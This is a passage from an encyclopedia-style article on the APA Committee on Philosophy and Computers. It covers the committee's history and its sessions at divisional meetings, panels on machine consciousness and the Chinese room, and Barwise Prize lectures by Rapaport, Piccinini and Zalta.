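# Sessions of the APA Committee on Philosophy and Computers at American Philosophical Association meetings

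## The committee and how its sessions were made

The Committee on Philosophy and Computers was part of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body of philosophers in the United States. It arranged panels, prize lectures and book discussions at the association's yearly meetings. Its periodical, the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, carried news of these sessions and some of their papers. The committee was at first interested in how philosophers could use computers in their own work. Its later sessions covered whether a machine could be conscious, what computation is, and the ethics of new technology. The APA scheduled it for closure in June 2020.

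### The APA and its meetings

Campbell (2002), in *The Ambivalence toward Teaching in the Early Years*, dates the APA in its present form to 1926–27, when regional associations founded in 1900 and 1901 merged. The association is still organised by region, and its three divisions, Eastern, Central and Pacific, each hold a large annual hotel conference, called the divisional meeting, that lasts several days. *Deadline to register for the 2019 Pacific Division meeting is tomorrow* (2019), an APA email to members, gives the number of sessions at that meeting as more than 250. Even in a busy year, the Committee on Philosophy and Computers held only one session at each meeting, well under one percent of the programme.

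Three sorts of session run side by side. The division's own programme consists mostly of symposia and colloquia. The *E2019 Meeting Program*, for the Eastern meeting of January 2019, begins with a symposium on the self, with one speaker and two commentators, alongside a colloquium on Hegel. Colloquium papers are short. Each speaker in the aesthetics colloquium at the 2018 Pacific meeting had an hour, according to Van Camp (2017), in *ASA Members at the APA Pacific Meeting*. Affiliated groups are outside societies that hold sessions at APA meetings, often in the evening. The Karl Jaspers Society of North America's *American Philosophical Association Meetings* lists one such session, shared with the Gabriel Marcel Society, from 7:40 to 10:40 p.m.

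A committee session falls somewhere between the two. The committee belongs to the APA, but it picks a topic and recruits speakers much as an outside society would. The American Philosophical Association's *2020 Pacific Division meeting highlights* (2020) lists committees and affiliated groups together as session sponsors, separately from the colloquia and symposia. On a printed programme, the only visible difference may be a line under the title. The usual wording, as in a flyer from the American Association of Philosophy Teachers for the 2019 Eastern meeting, is "Arranged by" followed by the name of an APA committee or an outside group. Other committees did the same. The APA Committee on Public Philosophy, for example, regularly sponsored panels at divisional meetings, including one in 2014 on civic projects that students had started.

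### From computer use to philosophy

Computers were first discussed at APA meetings as teaching aids. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy begins its *History* with talks at a 1984 teaching workshop in Toledo. In spring 1985, panelists at the meeting of the APA's Western Division (now the Central Division) compared programs for teaching logic. An association of philosophy teachers, not an APA committee, sponsored the panel. Conversations afterward led to a 1986 workshop at Cleveland State University, which grew into a yearly conference on computing and philosophy.

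IACAP's *CAP 1995 at Carnegie Mellon University* lists a report by Terrell Bynum, of Southern Connecticut State University, from the "APA Committee on Computer Use in the Professions". IACAP's *CAP 2002 at Carnegie Mellon* uses the committee's later name, listing Robert Cavalier as chair of the APA Committee on Philosophy and Computers and presenter of the Barwise Prize, an APA award for work in philosophy and computing.

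These were probably the same body, though this is an inference. LittleSis' biography *Terrell Bynum* calls him a past chairman of the committee under its later name. Peter Boltuc, a philosopher at the University of Illinois Springfield who edited the newsletter for thirteen years, recalled in the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (2012) that the early committee was "largely a group advocating the use of computers and the web among philosophers".

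The committee's charge, its official statement of purpose, fits that memory. When Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, became chair, he reprinted it in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (2016). The charge made it the committee's job to gather and pass on information about how philosophers use computers when they teach, do research, write and publish. The committee could also recommend actions or programs to the association, which is the closest the charge comes to mentioning conference sessions. It doesn't mention minds, computation or machine ethics, and the committee tried for years to rewrite it.

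Some of the committee's work was well within these limits. Davis and Wittkower consulted it on a statement about massive open online courses, free university courses that can reach thousands of students. In 2015–16 its chair, Thomas Powers, sat on an APA subcommittee on job interviews, where much of the discussion was about Skype.

A session at the Eastern meeting in Baltimore on 28 December 2007 is described in unusual detail because a reporter attended. Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, covered it three days later in *Upgrading to Philosophy 2.0* (2007). About twenty people came. According to its title, the session was about the ethics of emerging technologies, but the two talks were mostly about teaching and publishing.

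Marvin Croy, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, argued that teaching software saves less money than people expect. Software that adapts to each student needs AI, and good AI needs long research into how students learn. Reaching more students does not spread that cost, because they learn in more varied ways and the software needs further development to accommodate them. Croy's own program helped students build deductive proofs as diagrams, working forward from the premises and backward from the conclusion. To offer useful hints cheaply, it traced their steps with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices that lead from one state to the next. He had also given a class of fifty a test on recognising patterns of inference, and reported that it predicted "fairly well" who would end up below 65 percent. He found it strange to be both teacher and experimenter to the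 same people, and proposed asking for their informed consent.

Harriet Baber, of the University of San Diego, wanted philosophers to abandon paper journals and give their work away online. She rejected the usual defence of journals, that authors need an incentive, because academics draw salaries and most of their writing has little market value anyway. When the audience asked about refereeing, she replied that a journal only provides the venue for it and that colleagues could go on reviewing each other's work without one. She hoped the APA would help organise the change.

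The list of the committee's chairs has to be pieced together from what they wrote about themselves. Neither Bynum's biography nor that of the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson on IACAP's site gives dates for their terms as chair. Cavalier was chair in 2002. Croy, in *Marvin J. Croy*, gives his term as 2003 to 2007, and Powers, in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives his as 2013 to 2016, after a year as associate chair. Guarini followed in 2016, and Boltuc (2023), in *Curriculum Vitæ*, lists himself as chair for the last year, 2019–20. These sources don't identify a chair for the six years between Croy and Powers, and Boltuc's spring 2012 column mentions "the chair of the committee" without giving a name.

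The members in autumn 2016, besides Guarini, were Colin Allen, William Barry, Gary Mar, Fritz McDonald, Susan Schneider, Dylan Wittkower and Boltuc. Boltuc had been on the committee since 2004, under at least four chairs, and had edited the newsletter since 2007. Much of the available information about the sessions comes from him.

### One session from start to finish: San Diego, 2018

McDonald organised the committee's session for the 2018 Pacific meeting, and his call for panelists is still on the online events calendar PhilEvents, as *CFP* ("call for papers"). The session was about new technology for teaching philosophy online, both in fully online courses and in hybrids that also meet in person. The topics he suggested were videoconferencing and recorded video, social media, games, virtual and augmented reality, podcasts and mobile devices. Above all he wanted practical advice. Applicants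 had to send a 300-word abstract and a CV by 2 October 2017. McDonald would choose the speakers, and he promised successful applicants an answer by 10 October. The APA would set the day and hour once it had approved the session.

The American Philosophical Association's *APA Pacific Division 2018 Meeting Program* (2017) lists the meeting for 28 to 31 March 2018 at the Westin hotel in San Diego's Gaslamp Quarter, though McDonald's call has it ending on 1 April. McDonald's session is easy to confuse with another at the same meeting. Two other APA committees, one on teaching and one on two-year colleges, had posted a separate call on PhilEvents for a panel on teaching philosophy online, with a deadline of 15 September and talks of about fifteen minutes. A CV entry that reads "online teaching, Pacific APA, 2018" could refer to either session.

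McDonald's session very probably took place. In the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (2018), Guarini reported that the committee's sessions at all three meetings that year were "well attended". Elsewhere in the issue, he and Boltuc counted one session per meeting, so the Pacific session was very likely McDonald's. The panelists remain unidentified because Guarini gave no title or speakers, and McDonald wrote his call before there were any speakers.

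The same issue has three papers on online teaching, which may have come from the San Diego panel. McDonald wrote about the mixed blessings of teaching synchronous courses, in which everyone is online at the same time. Adrienne Anderson, a student, was sceptical of the online philosophy courses she had taken, largely because they had so little of that shared time and no bodily presence. Jeff Harmon, an administrator, wrote about how online programmes can last in a crowded market. A professor, a student and an administrator would make a sensible panel, but an editor who wanted three points of view could also have commissioned the papers. Boltuc introduced them without mentioning San Diego, though he sometimes noted when a paper came from an APA meeting, as he had in 2016 with one by Roxanne Kurtz on avatars. McDonald's paper is the most likely of the three to have started as a talk there, since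 he ran the session and live video was first on his list of topics. The other two are linked to the session only by their subject and year.

### What the surviving record can prove

San Diego is a fairly typical case. A call for panelists is good evidence of who organised a session and what they planned, but not of what happened afterwards. The official programme is better evidence because it gives names, times and titles, but the APA prepares it before the meeting. Ned Block, for example, was invited to the committee's session at the 2012 Central meeting but was ill and did not come, which we know because Boltuc reported it in the newsletter. Programmes also contain mistakes. The one for the 2019 Eastern meeting lists Wednesday, January 5 after Tuesday, January 8.

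The main evidence that sessions took place is the notes that chairs and editors wrote afterwards. These people had organised the sessions, and by 2018 they were also arguing that the committee should survive. "Well attended" is hard to judge without a number. Boltuc's description of people sitting on the floor and in the doorway at the 2012 session is more useful, because it is the sort of detail someone who was there would remember. The Baltimore report of 2007 gives a headcount, and its author had no stake in the committee.

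Printed papers are the best guide to what speakers argued, though authors revise before they publish. They are less reliable about when and where the speakers gave their talks. In the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (2017), Boltuc placed William Rapaport's Barwise Prize lecture at the 2016 Eastern meeting. The Blog of the APA's *APA Newsletters, Spring 2017 Edition* (2017) puts it at the 2017 Eastern meeting in Baltimore. The blog is probably right, because it names the city and the Eastern Division had met that January, only months before the issue came out.

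CVs can give the date of a talk without mentioning the committee. Boltuc's CV dates his talk at the 2012 Central meeting to 17 February but describes the occasion only as an "Invited Session". The newsletter identifies it as a committee session.

The coverage varies widely from year to year. It is best between 2016 and 2019, when Guarini wrote regular notes and the APA had begun to put more online, but even then there are gaps. The APA blog's tag for lists of committee sessions, *Committee Sponsored Sessions*, holds three posts, one for each divisional meeting of 2017. Technical problems affected coverage around 2011 and 2012. Boltuc complained that a year of problems with the APA's website had reduced the newsletter to PDF files and pushed it down the search results, and that back issues were returning only gradually.

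The years before 2007 are the least documented. For most of that time, the record consists of the names of a few chairs, a conference report by Bynum known only by its title, and occasional lines in CVs. Boltuc lists a talk, "Computers Contra Physicalism", at an APA meeting in New York in December 2005. He was already a member of the committee, and the subject would have suited it, but it is unclear from the entry who arranged the session.

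## Panels on machine consciousness and understanding

At least two of the committee's sessions, at the Central Division meetings in 2012 and 2018, were about machine consciousness, the question of whether an artificial system could have experiences. The newsletter later printed a paper from the 2012 panel and also printed work by a philosopher who held nearly the opposite view.

### The 2012 panel in Chicago

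The Brains Blog's *For those going to the Central APA next week* lists the panel for Friday 17 February, 3 to 6 p.m., at the Palmer House hotel in Chicago. The post omits the year, which was 2012. Philosophy News' *Epistemology at the APA Central Meeting* dates the 2012 Central meeting in Chicago to 15–18 February, 17 February fell on a Friday that year, and Boltuc's CV lists him as speaking there on that day.

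David Leech Anderson, of Illinois State University, organised and chaired the session, giving each speaker 35 minutes. Ned Block, of New York University, was to open with "Can thinking about machines help us understand consciousness?" Boltuc came next with "Non-reductive machine consciousness", then Terry Horgan, of the University of Arizona, with "The Real Moral of the Chinese Room: Understanding Requires Understanding-Phenomenology". Robert Van Gulick, of Syracuse University, was last, with "Humans and other conscious machines – one way or many?" Block was ill, so the audience heard at most three of the four talks.

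Horgan's paper stayed in circulation the longest. The newsletter printed it in 2013 and again in its last spring, 2020, among papers "From the Archives" (contents list in American Philosophical Association, *The spring 2020 APA newsletters are available*, 2020).

### Horgan on the Chinese room

The Chinese room is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle sits alone in a room and follows a computer program to respond to Chinese characters slipped under the door. He knows no Chinese, but the program is good enough that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it look as if it understands a language but can't make it understand one. His broader conclusion is that the mind is not a computer program. A common reply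 is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

For Searle, what the man lacks is meaning: he has the shapes of the characters and nothing else. Horgan thought that the man lacks an experience. Philosophers call what it is like to be in a mental state its phenomenology. Pain has one, and so does seeing red. It is much less clear that thinking does, beyond the words and images that run through one's head. In Fürst, in *On the Conceivability of a Cognitive Phenomenology Zombie*, the people who say that it doesn't are "conservatives", and those who say that thought has a phenomenology of its own are "liberals". Horgan is a liberal, and Fürst describes the pair of imaginary twins on which he rests his case. With the conclusion from the title of his Chicago talk added, the argument goes like this:

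1. We can conceive of two men who behave in the same way and have the same sensory experiences, although one understands Chinese and the other does not.
2. What it is like to be them differs. When someone speaks to them in Chinese, one has the experience of grasping what the words mean, and the other has only the sounds.
3. This difference can't be sensory, because their sensory experiences are the same.
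4. So there is a phenomenology of understanding, over and above the phenomenology of the senses.
5. The man without it does not understand Chinese, however well he answers. Understanding therefore requires this phenomenology.

If this is right, neither improving the program nor putting it in a robot with cameras and arms would help the man in the room, unless the change also produced the experience. But nothing in the argument limits the experience to brains, and a machine that had it would meet Horgan's requirement.

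Horgan had other reasons for believing in such experiences. With John Tienson he had argued that intentionality, the way mental states are about things, can't be separated from phenomenology. Horgan and Tienson begin with someone who sees a red pen on a table. The red appears as a property of the pen, and the pen appears at a certain place in a room, so the experience is already about objects in space. In *From Agentive Phenomenology to Cognitive Phenomenology*, Horgan starts instead from what it is like to act, and tries to lead the reader from there to a phenomenology of thought. He thought denying it would require "implausible bullet-biting".

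The first step of the twins argument can be challenged. A person who knows a language hears it differently, as separate words accompanied by images and bits of inner speech. A conservative can say that all of this is sensory, and that once the twins share it, it's no longer obvious that one of them is missing anything. Fürst's own criticism also concerns how much the conceivability of the uncomprehending twin can show. Wilson, in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, criticizes Horgan and Tienson's wider thesis that intentionality is inseparable from phenomenology. He argues that intentionality has several dimensions, and that the thesis faces problems when they are considered separately.

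Horgan's conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the claim that understanding has its own phenomenology. The phenomenology might usually accompany understanding, as a feeling of effort accompanies lifting a heavy box, without being what understanding consists in. The twins example can't settle this, since Horgan stipulates from the start that one twin doesn't understand. A Chinese speaker in dreamless sleep also seems to understand Chinese, in the ordinary sense of knowing the language. Horgan's conclusion is more believable if "understanding" means the event of taking in a sentence.

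### Rapaport and the case for symbols

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had defended the opposite view since 1988. He restated it in "Semantics as Syntax", the lead article in the American Philosophical Association's fall 2017 newsletter. Rapaport argued that a computer can understand natural language by manipulating the symbols in its knowledge base in a suitable way. He answered Searle's slogan that syntax does not suffice for semantics by claiming that semantics is nothing but syntax.

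Rapaport defines syntax more broadly than grammar, as the study of the marks in a system, their properties and their relations to one another, without reference to anything they might mean. He avoids the word "symbol" because many people take a symbol to have a meaning already. He defines semantics as the study of the relations between two systems, one that needs interpreting and one that supplies the interpretation.

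To show how much a reader can do with marks alone, he invents a system of letters, numerals and punctuation. Rules fix which strings of marks are allowed and which can follow from which. One rule allows B to be derived from F3(A, B) and A. By applying the rules, a reader can derive F3(A0, A0) without any premises and without knowing what it means. Readers who have studied logic will notice that F3 behaves like "if … then", so the string can be read as "if A0, then A0".

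Rapaport agrees that we have to go outside the system to say what the marks mean. We need a second domain, containing the things the marks stand for, and a mapping between the two domains. But he defines syntax as the study of the properties of things and the relations among them, so studying the second domain is also syntax. As he puts it, "ontology is simply the syntax of the semantic domain". The fact that semantics needs a second domain therefore favors Searle less than it first appears to. Rapaport adds that we can seldom just point at what a mark means, and usually have to describe it in more marks.

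The last step is to treat both domains as one. If the marks and the things they stand for belong to a single system, the relations between them are internal to that system, so they count as syntax too. A child who learns the word "dog", for example, connects it with the sight and sound of dogs, and the brain stores records of those just as it stores the word. A computer could connect its words with its own records of images and sounds in the same way.

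This is a good reply to Searle. The man in the room has Chinese characters but nothing to connect them with, so a system with the right internal connections would be better off than he is. Whether those connections amount to meaning is still disputable, because the system has only a record of a dog, not the dog itself. But Rapaport can say that the same is true of human brains.

Rapaport's account is not much of a reply to Horgan. The uncomprehending twin could have every one of these connections in his head and still, by hypothesis, lack the experience of understanding. Rapaport would have to say that he understands Chinese anyway. That sounds odd, but Horgan's description of the case is odd too. The twins behave alike, so the man who understands nothing will insist, in Chinese and in English, that he understands perfectly well. Since something other than the experience of understanding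 makes him say so, it is hard to see why we should trust the same words from his twin, or from ourselves, as evidence of that experience. Horgan can answer that each of us knows it from our own case. That may be true, but it doesn't help us judge anyone else's case, least of all a machine's.

The disagreement is partly about whether "understanding" means an ability or an experience. If it means an ability, Rapaport's account is more useful and we can test a machine for understanding, but no amount of testing will be enough if it means an experience.

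The newsletter returned to the subject a year later, in its fall 2018 issue. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected to Rapaport that our understanding is "bound up with subjective understanding", which is close to Horgan's point. Introducing the exchange, Boltuc thought that Rapaport seemed to be "going for a draw" in his response and had made a stronger case in an interview in the same issue. Boltuc was not neutral, since he had defended a non-reductive view of consciousness himself.

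### What Boltuc's view allows machines

A reductive account of consciousness explains it fully in other terms, for instance as a certain kind of information processing. Boltuc rejects such accounts of first-person consciousness, the fact that there is someone for whom things are a certain way. But he thinks it is a natural product of the brain. White (2016) calls this position "naturalistic non-reductionist" and uses it to introduce a case for research on artificial consciousness. Brains are hard to study directly, and White argues that work on artificial systems is a necessary complement to work on living ones.

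The phrase "non-reductive machine consciousness" can look like a contradiction, because philosophers who think that experience is irreducible often conclude, as Lynne Rudder Baker did, that machines can't have it. Don Berkich sets out her argument in an article in the fall 2018 issue: an agent must be able to form intentions, forming intentions takes an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines have no such perspective. She calls this perspective irreducible because no description can replace the word "I". For example, Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without knowing that he is demanding his own capture. Berkich points out that Baker needs a stronger premise than the one she states. To show that computers can't act, she has to show that machines *necessarily* lack a first-person perspective, not merely that today's machines do.

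Boltuc denies that stronger premise. If the brain produces first-person consciousness by some natural process, then scientists may one day identify it, and engineers could in principle build a machine that does the same. He calls this the engineering thesis. Engineers wouldn't need to explain why the process feels like anything, just as people could make fire long before they understood combustion. But the machine would have to reproduce the process. A robot that detects red and stops at red lights has a kind of functional consciousness, but Boltuc doesn't think this is enough to make it a subject of experience.

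Boltuc's view allows that machines could be conscious in principle but sets a strict standard for existing ones. Its practical weakness is that engineers who copy what they take to be the right process can't tell from the machine's behaviour whether they have succeeded, because on Boltuc's own view a machine without experience could behave in the same way. They would have to rely on a theory, drawn from humans and other animals, about which features of the brain matter. Those features might turn out to be biological, in which case the conscious machine would have to be something like living tissue.

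Block now takes very seriously the possibility that consciousness requires biology. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about one of his papers, explains this possibility by distinguishing the causal roles that make up a computation from the "subcomputational" processes that fill them. An adding machine can do the same sums with gears or with transistors. Many theories of consciousness likewise treat neurons as one possible material among others, and Block argues that they neglect a compelling alternative, that the biological material is necessary. He grants that the underlying processes can also be described as computations, but replies that at some lower level there is something that isn't computational. According to Mindscape, a podcast that interviewed him, Block has long held the more general view that consciousness involves more than the function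 of inputs and outputs. The 2025 argument may not reflect what he would have said in his 2012 talk, which he never gave.

He is on one side of a division among experts. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), it is a mainstream view among leading experts that there is a substantial probability of conscious AI in the near term, but prominent theorists including Block, Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth think it is far off, if it's possible at all.

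Van Gulick's title is the only evidence of what his talk covered. He evidently counted humans as conscious machines and asked whether there is one way to be such a machine or several, but the title doesn't show which answer he gave.

### The 2018 panel and the planned sequel

The committee returned to machine consciousness at the 2018 Central meeting, this time with Boltuc chairing. In the fall 2017 newsletter, Guarini announced a programme of papers by philosophers and what he called "leading AI experts". He later reported that the year's sessions were well attended, which is good evidence that the panel took place, but he didn't say which of the announced speakers came.

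Gualtiero Piccinini, a member of the committee, was scheduled to speak on "The Myth of Mind Uploading". Uploading is the idea that a person could survive death by moving their mind to a computer. Piccinini's later chapter of the same title breaks this idea into three assumptions: that we could build realistic computer simulations of human brains, that the simulations would have conscious minds like ours, and that the original person would survive as the simulation. He finds the first two implausible and the third false.

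The assumptions are independent, which makes the case against uploading stronger than the case against machine consciousness. Someone convinced by Rapaport might accept that a simulation could understand, and even that it could be conscious, but would still have to explain why it is the same person. If the scan left the brain unharmed, the person would wake up where they were before, and the simulation would be somebody else with the same memories. Destroying the brain during the scan would leave only the simulation, but wouldn't obviously make it the original person. Some philosophers answer that survival is just the continuation of memories and character, whatever carries them, and they would find Piccinini's third verdict the hardest to accept.

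"Three Senses of Effectively Computable" was a joint paper by Boltuc and Jack Copeland, a philosopher known for his work on Alan Turing. In the usual sense, a function is effectively computable if a person could calculate its values with pencil and paper by following fixed rules that call for no insight. The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine, Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, can compute every such function. Guarini's announcement does not list the three senses, but Copeland has long distinguished what a human clerk can compute by rule from what any possible physical machine could compute, and this distinction bears on the panel's subject. To conclude from the Church–Turing thesis that a computer could simulate the brain, as people sometimes do, one must also assume that the brain does nothing the clerk couldn't do, which is a claim about physics and biology.

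Stephen Thaler's paper, "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", takes its title from his invention, known as DABUS. His company, Imagination Engines, describes it as a large number of neural networks running on several computers. Each network holds some concepts. Occasionally a few networks link up to form a compound concept, which sets off a chain of other networks representing its consequences. If the chain ends in a network that triggers a simulated release of "reward neurotransmitters", all the chain's links become stronger. A compound with two rewarding chains gets a double boost. Over time, useful combinations should survive and the others fade. Introducing an interview with Thaler in the fall 2017 issue, Boltuc compared this processing to dreaming and said it seemed useful in product development, investment strategies and the arts.

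Thaler claims that DABUS is sentient. His company describes the mechanism as a way of generating ideas and keeping the ones that score well. A simulated neurotransmitter strengthens a connection, which could happen whether or not the system felt anything. Horgan and Boltuc would both want to know what else makes DABUS a subject of experience, since having "sentience" in its name is not evidence that it is one.

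Troy Kelley's paper was on robot psychology, and Guarini gave no title for it. The newsletter's 2020 selection from its archives includes an article by Kelley and Vladislav Veksler on the computational benefits of sleep, boredom and distraction. That project is more modest than Thaler's, because researchers can test whether a robot works better if it sometimes loses interest in what it is doing without deciding whether it is ever bored in the way people are.

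Guarini wrote in fall 2018 that the committee was "working on a sequel" for the 2019 Central meeting. He named no speakers, and there is no confirmation that the session took place. The contents list for the spring 2019 newsletter, which the American Philosophical Association (2019) sent to members, includes three papers that would have suited such a panel: Igor Aleksander on the logic of conscious machines, Magnus Johnsson on conscious machine perception, and Copeland and Diane Proudfoot on "Turing's Mystery Machine". But the list doesn't connect any of them with a meeting, and Boltuc regularly printed work on machine consciousness that was unrelated to any meeting.

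## Prize lectures and panels on computation, ethics and data

The committee also chose the winners of the Barwise Prize, which the APA gives for "significant and sustained contributions" to philosophy and computing. The prize commemorates Jon Barwise, a logician who taught at Stanford and Indiana universities. He died in 2000 at 57, according to the University of Missouri–St. Louis article *Gualtiero Piccinini honored with K. Jon Barwise Prize for work in philosophy and computation*. Winners receive a plaque and must give two talks, which the Blog of the APA's *Edward Zalta Wins the 2016 Barwise Prize* (2017) describes as a keynote at a conference on computing and philosophy and a talk at an APA divisional meeting.

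Patrick Suppes of Stanford received the first prize in 2002 at the computing and philosophy conference at Carnegie Mellon, with no visible connection to a divisional meeting. The IACAP programme also lists a lecture by him there, "A Retrospective on Instructional Computing". Its topic was close to the committee's original concern with computers in teaching, but later lectures moved well away from that concern. The prize has continued since the committee ended, and Philosophy News' *APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners* lists winners for 2025 and 2026.

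### Rapaport on what computer science is

William Rapaport won the prize for 2015 and collected it at the 2016 Eastern meeting in Washington, according to the University at Buffalo's *Rapaport receives APA's Barwise Prize Award* (2016). His lecture, "What Is Computer Science?", is listed for 2 p.m. on 5 January 2017 in Baltimore in the Blog of the APA's *Major Sessions at the APA 2017 Eastern Division Meeting*. In the printed version, Rapaport thanks Thomas Powers and Richard Rubin for their comments at the 2017 session. The newsletter wrongly dates the lecture to the 2016 meeting, probably because he received the award there.

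Universities have practical reasons to ask Rapaport's question of what computer science is. They have to decide whether the department belongs with science or engineering, and whether beginners should learn programming or the mathematics behind it. Rapaport also wanted to know whether the subject has a nature of its own. He doubted that it has a strict definition, but he found "whatever computer scientists do" unsatisfying, so he worked through the definitions computer scientists had proposed.

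Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon argued that there can be a science of any phenomenon, and that since computers exist, computer science is the study of computers. Michael Loui objected that there are toasters but no science of toasters. A more serious objection was that computer scientists also study algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers carry out. The three responded by widening their definition to include algorithms and other "surrounding phenomena". Donald Knuth started with algorithms and then added computers, because people are too slow and imprecise to carry out any but the simplest algorithms themselves. Rapaport points out that the two definitions end up covering the same things.

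Barwise had preferred to call computers information processors. Rapaport objected that "information" has several technical senses and otherwise means little more than "data". Stuart Shapiro, who had taught Rapaport AI, defined computer science as the science of procedures, including imprecise ones such as recipes, and thought that studying it should help people write better cookbooks. Frederick Brooks denied that it was a science, arguing that scientists build things in order to study, whereas computer scientists, like engineers, study in order to build things. Rapaport replied that computer scientists also discover laws, for example about what no computer can do.

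His own answer is that computer science is a family of subjects that grew out of the mathematics of algorithms and the construction of calculating machines. Its central question is what can be computed, and how. The other four are what can be computed efficiently, practically and physically, and what *should* be computed.

Rapaport accepts the Church–Turing thesis, so for him "computable" means computable by a Turing machine. Such a machine needs only two symbols, 0 and 1, three actions (moving, printing and halting), and the ability to perform actions in sequence, choose between them and repeat them. Some problems are not computable, such as determining, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop.

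An argument among Rapaport's colleagues in Buffalo shows why he needs more than the first question. They disagreed about whether a program could schedule final exams without clashes and in rooms of the right size. Some thought this was trivial, while others thought no such algorithm existed, since the administration had never managed to produce such a schedule. The problem is computable but NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody knew an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. In practice people use a heuristic, which Rapaport defines as an algorithm for a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one.

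AI fits into this scheme as the question of how much of cognition is computable. The fifth question is about ethics. It covers whether an algorithm should make decisions for a self-driving car even if it can, whether we should build artificial minds even if we can, and what we would owe them. Rapaport notes that the computer scientist Jeannette Wing's list of five deep questions about computing has no equivalent. The fifth question is also the hardest of his five to derive from the first, because whether to hand over a decision depends partly on what a program can do, but also on who might be harmed and who will be responsible, and a theory of computability doesn't help with those.

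In the fall 2018 American Philosophical Association newsletter, Selmer Bringsjord objected that computer science is part of mathematical logic, according to Boltuc's summary in the same issue. This view fits the questions about building and using computers, which Rapaport deliberately included, less well than it fits the question of what can be computed.

### Piccinini on which things compute

A Turing machine is a mathematical idea, and Rapaport's lecture doesn't explain in any detail what makes a physical object a computer. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation: A Mechanistic Account* (2015) addresses this question, and in fall 2018 Guarini wrote that the committee was "looking to organize" a panel on the book for the 2019 Eastern meeting. He named no critics, and there is no confirmation that the panel took place.

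If an object computes whenever we can match its successive states with the steps of a computation, as one simple view holds, then nearly everything computes. A rock warming in the sun goes through so many states that, with enough ingenuity, we could match them with the steps of almost any program. It would then no longer be interesting that a brain computes. Piccinini has remained concerned with this problem. According to UMSL, he and Neal Anderson were writing a critical examination of "pancomputationalism", the view that every physical process is a computation.

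On the mechanistic account, a computer is a system of organised parts whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule. Because it has a function, it can malfunction, as a calculator does when it gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2. A rock has no function, so nothing it does is a mistake. The rule must also be "medium-independent", meaning that it depends on the differences between the states and not on what they are made of. An adding machine's rule meets this condition, so the machine is a computer. A stomach also has parts and a function, but it is not a computer, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food.

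This definition leaves out meaning. In his lecture, Rapaport cites Piccinini, who disagrees with the prize's namesake and argues that computing can't be the same as processing semantic information, because semantic information requires representation and computation does not.

Many philosophers think he leaves out too much. Some circuit components give a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a component computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does. It seems we have to know what the voltages represent before we can say which function it computes. A defender of the mechanistic account can answer that the component does the same thing with its voltages whatever labels we use, and that this is the computation. This answer works well for a circuit but is less helpful to a psychologist who wants to know whether someone's brain is adding, since adding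 is an operation on numbers.

Piccinini was already working on these ideas in 2002, when his "Computing Mechanisms" was on the programme of the conference where Suppes received the first Barwise Prize. Piccinini won the prize himself for 2018. In Daily Nous' *Piccinini Wins Barwise Prize*, Guarini credits his mechanistic account with deepening "our understanding of physical computation". Piccinini was a member of the committee that awarded the prize, and his term was due to end in 2018.

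Guarini also mentioned a possible session on Alan Turing's work in 2019 or 2020. The committee had not decided which year, and he gave no specific topic or speakers.

### Zalta on correcting metaphysics by computer

Edward Zalta, of Stanford, is the principal editor of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and uses computers to test metaphysical theories in some of his own research. When the committee chose him for the 2016 prize, it didn't know that he had known Barwise personally. The fall 2017 newsletter of the American Philosophical Association listed his lecture, "How Computational Results Can Improve Metaphysics: Case Study", for 3 January 2018, from 1 to 3 p.m., with Gary Mar as chair and Christopher Menzel, of Texas A&M University, and Branden Fitelson, of Northeastern University, as commentators. Zalta has co-written papers with each commentator.

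The meeting was in Savannah, Georgia, and heavy snow kept some speakers away. Afterwards, in *APA Eastern* (2018), the Blog of the APA offered to publish papers by people who had been unable to present. Guarini later remarked that the 2018 sessions, which included those at the Eastern meeting, were well attended, so the lecture probably went ahead, though perhaps without some of the planned participants.

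The title doesn't identify the case, but a good candidate is a discovery about Zalta's theory of abstract objects, such as numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters. In *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) call this discovery the highlight of their joint project.

The theory distinguishes two ways of having a property. Pinkerton, a real detective, *exemplifies* being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes only *encodes* it, because the stories describe him that way. Holmes exemplifies being a fictional character. The theory's main axiom is that, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

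Such a generous axiom invites paradox. Romane Clark described one in 1978, and George Boolos later reconstructed it independently:

1. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify.
2. By the axiom, there is an abstract object that encodes K and nothing else. Call it *a*.
3. Suppose that *a* exemplifies K. Then *a* encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it doesn't exemplify K.
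4. Suppose instead that *a* does not exemplify K. Then K is a property that *a* encodes but doesn't exemplify, so *a* exemplifies K after all.

Zalta had blocked the paradox with a rule of grammar that barred claims about encoding from any formula defining a property. This ruled out the definition of K. But the rule made an exception for claims inside a description, a phrase of the form "the object that …".

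Daniel Kirchner, then a master's student, represented the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof and can find some steps automatically. The researchers wanted to confirm a basic principle of the theory, that an object has the property of being so-and-so exactly when it is so-and-so. They couldn't confirm it for some properties whose definitions contained descriptions. When they assumed the principle for those properties too, they derived a contradiction.

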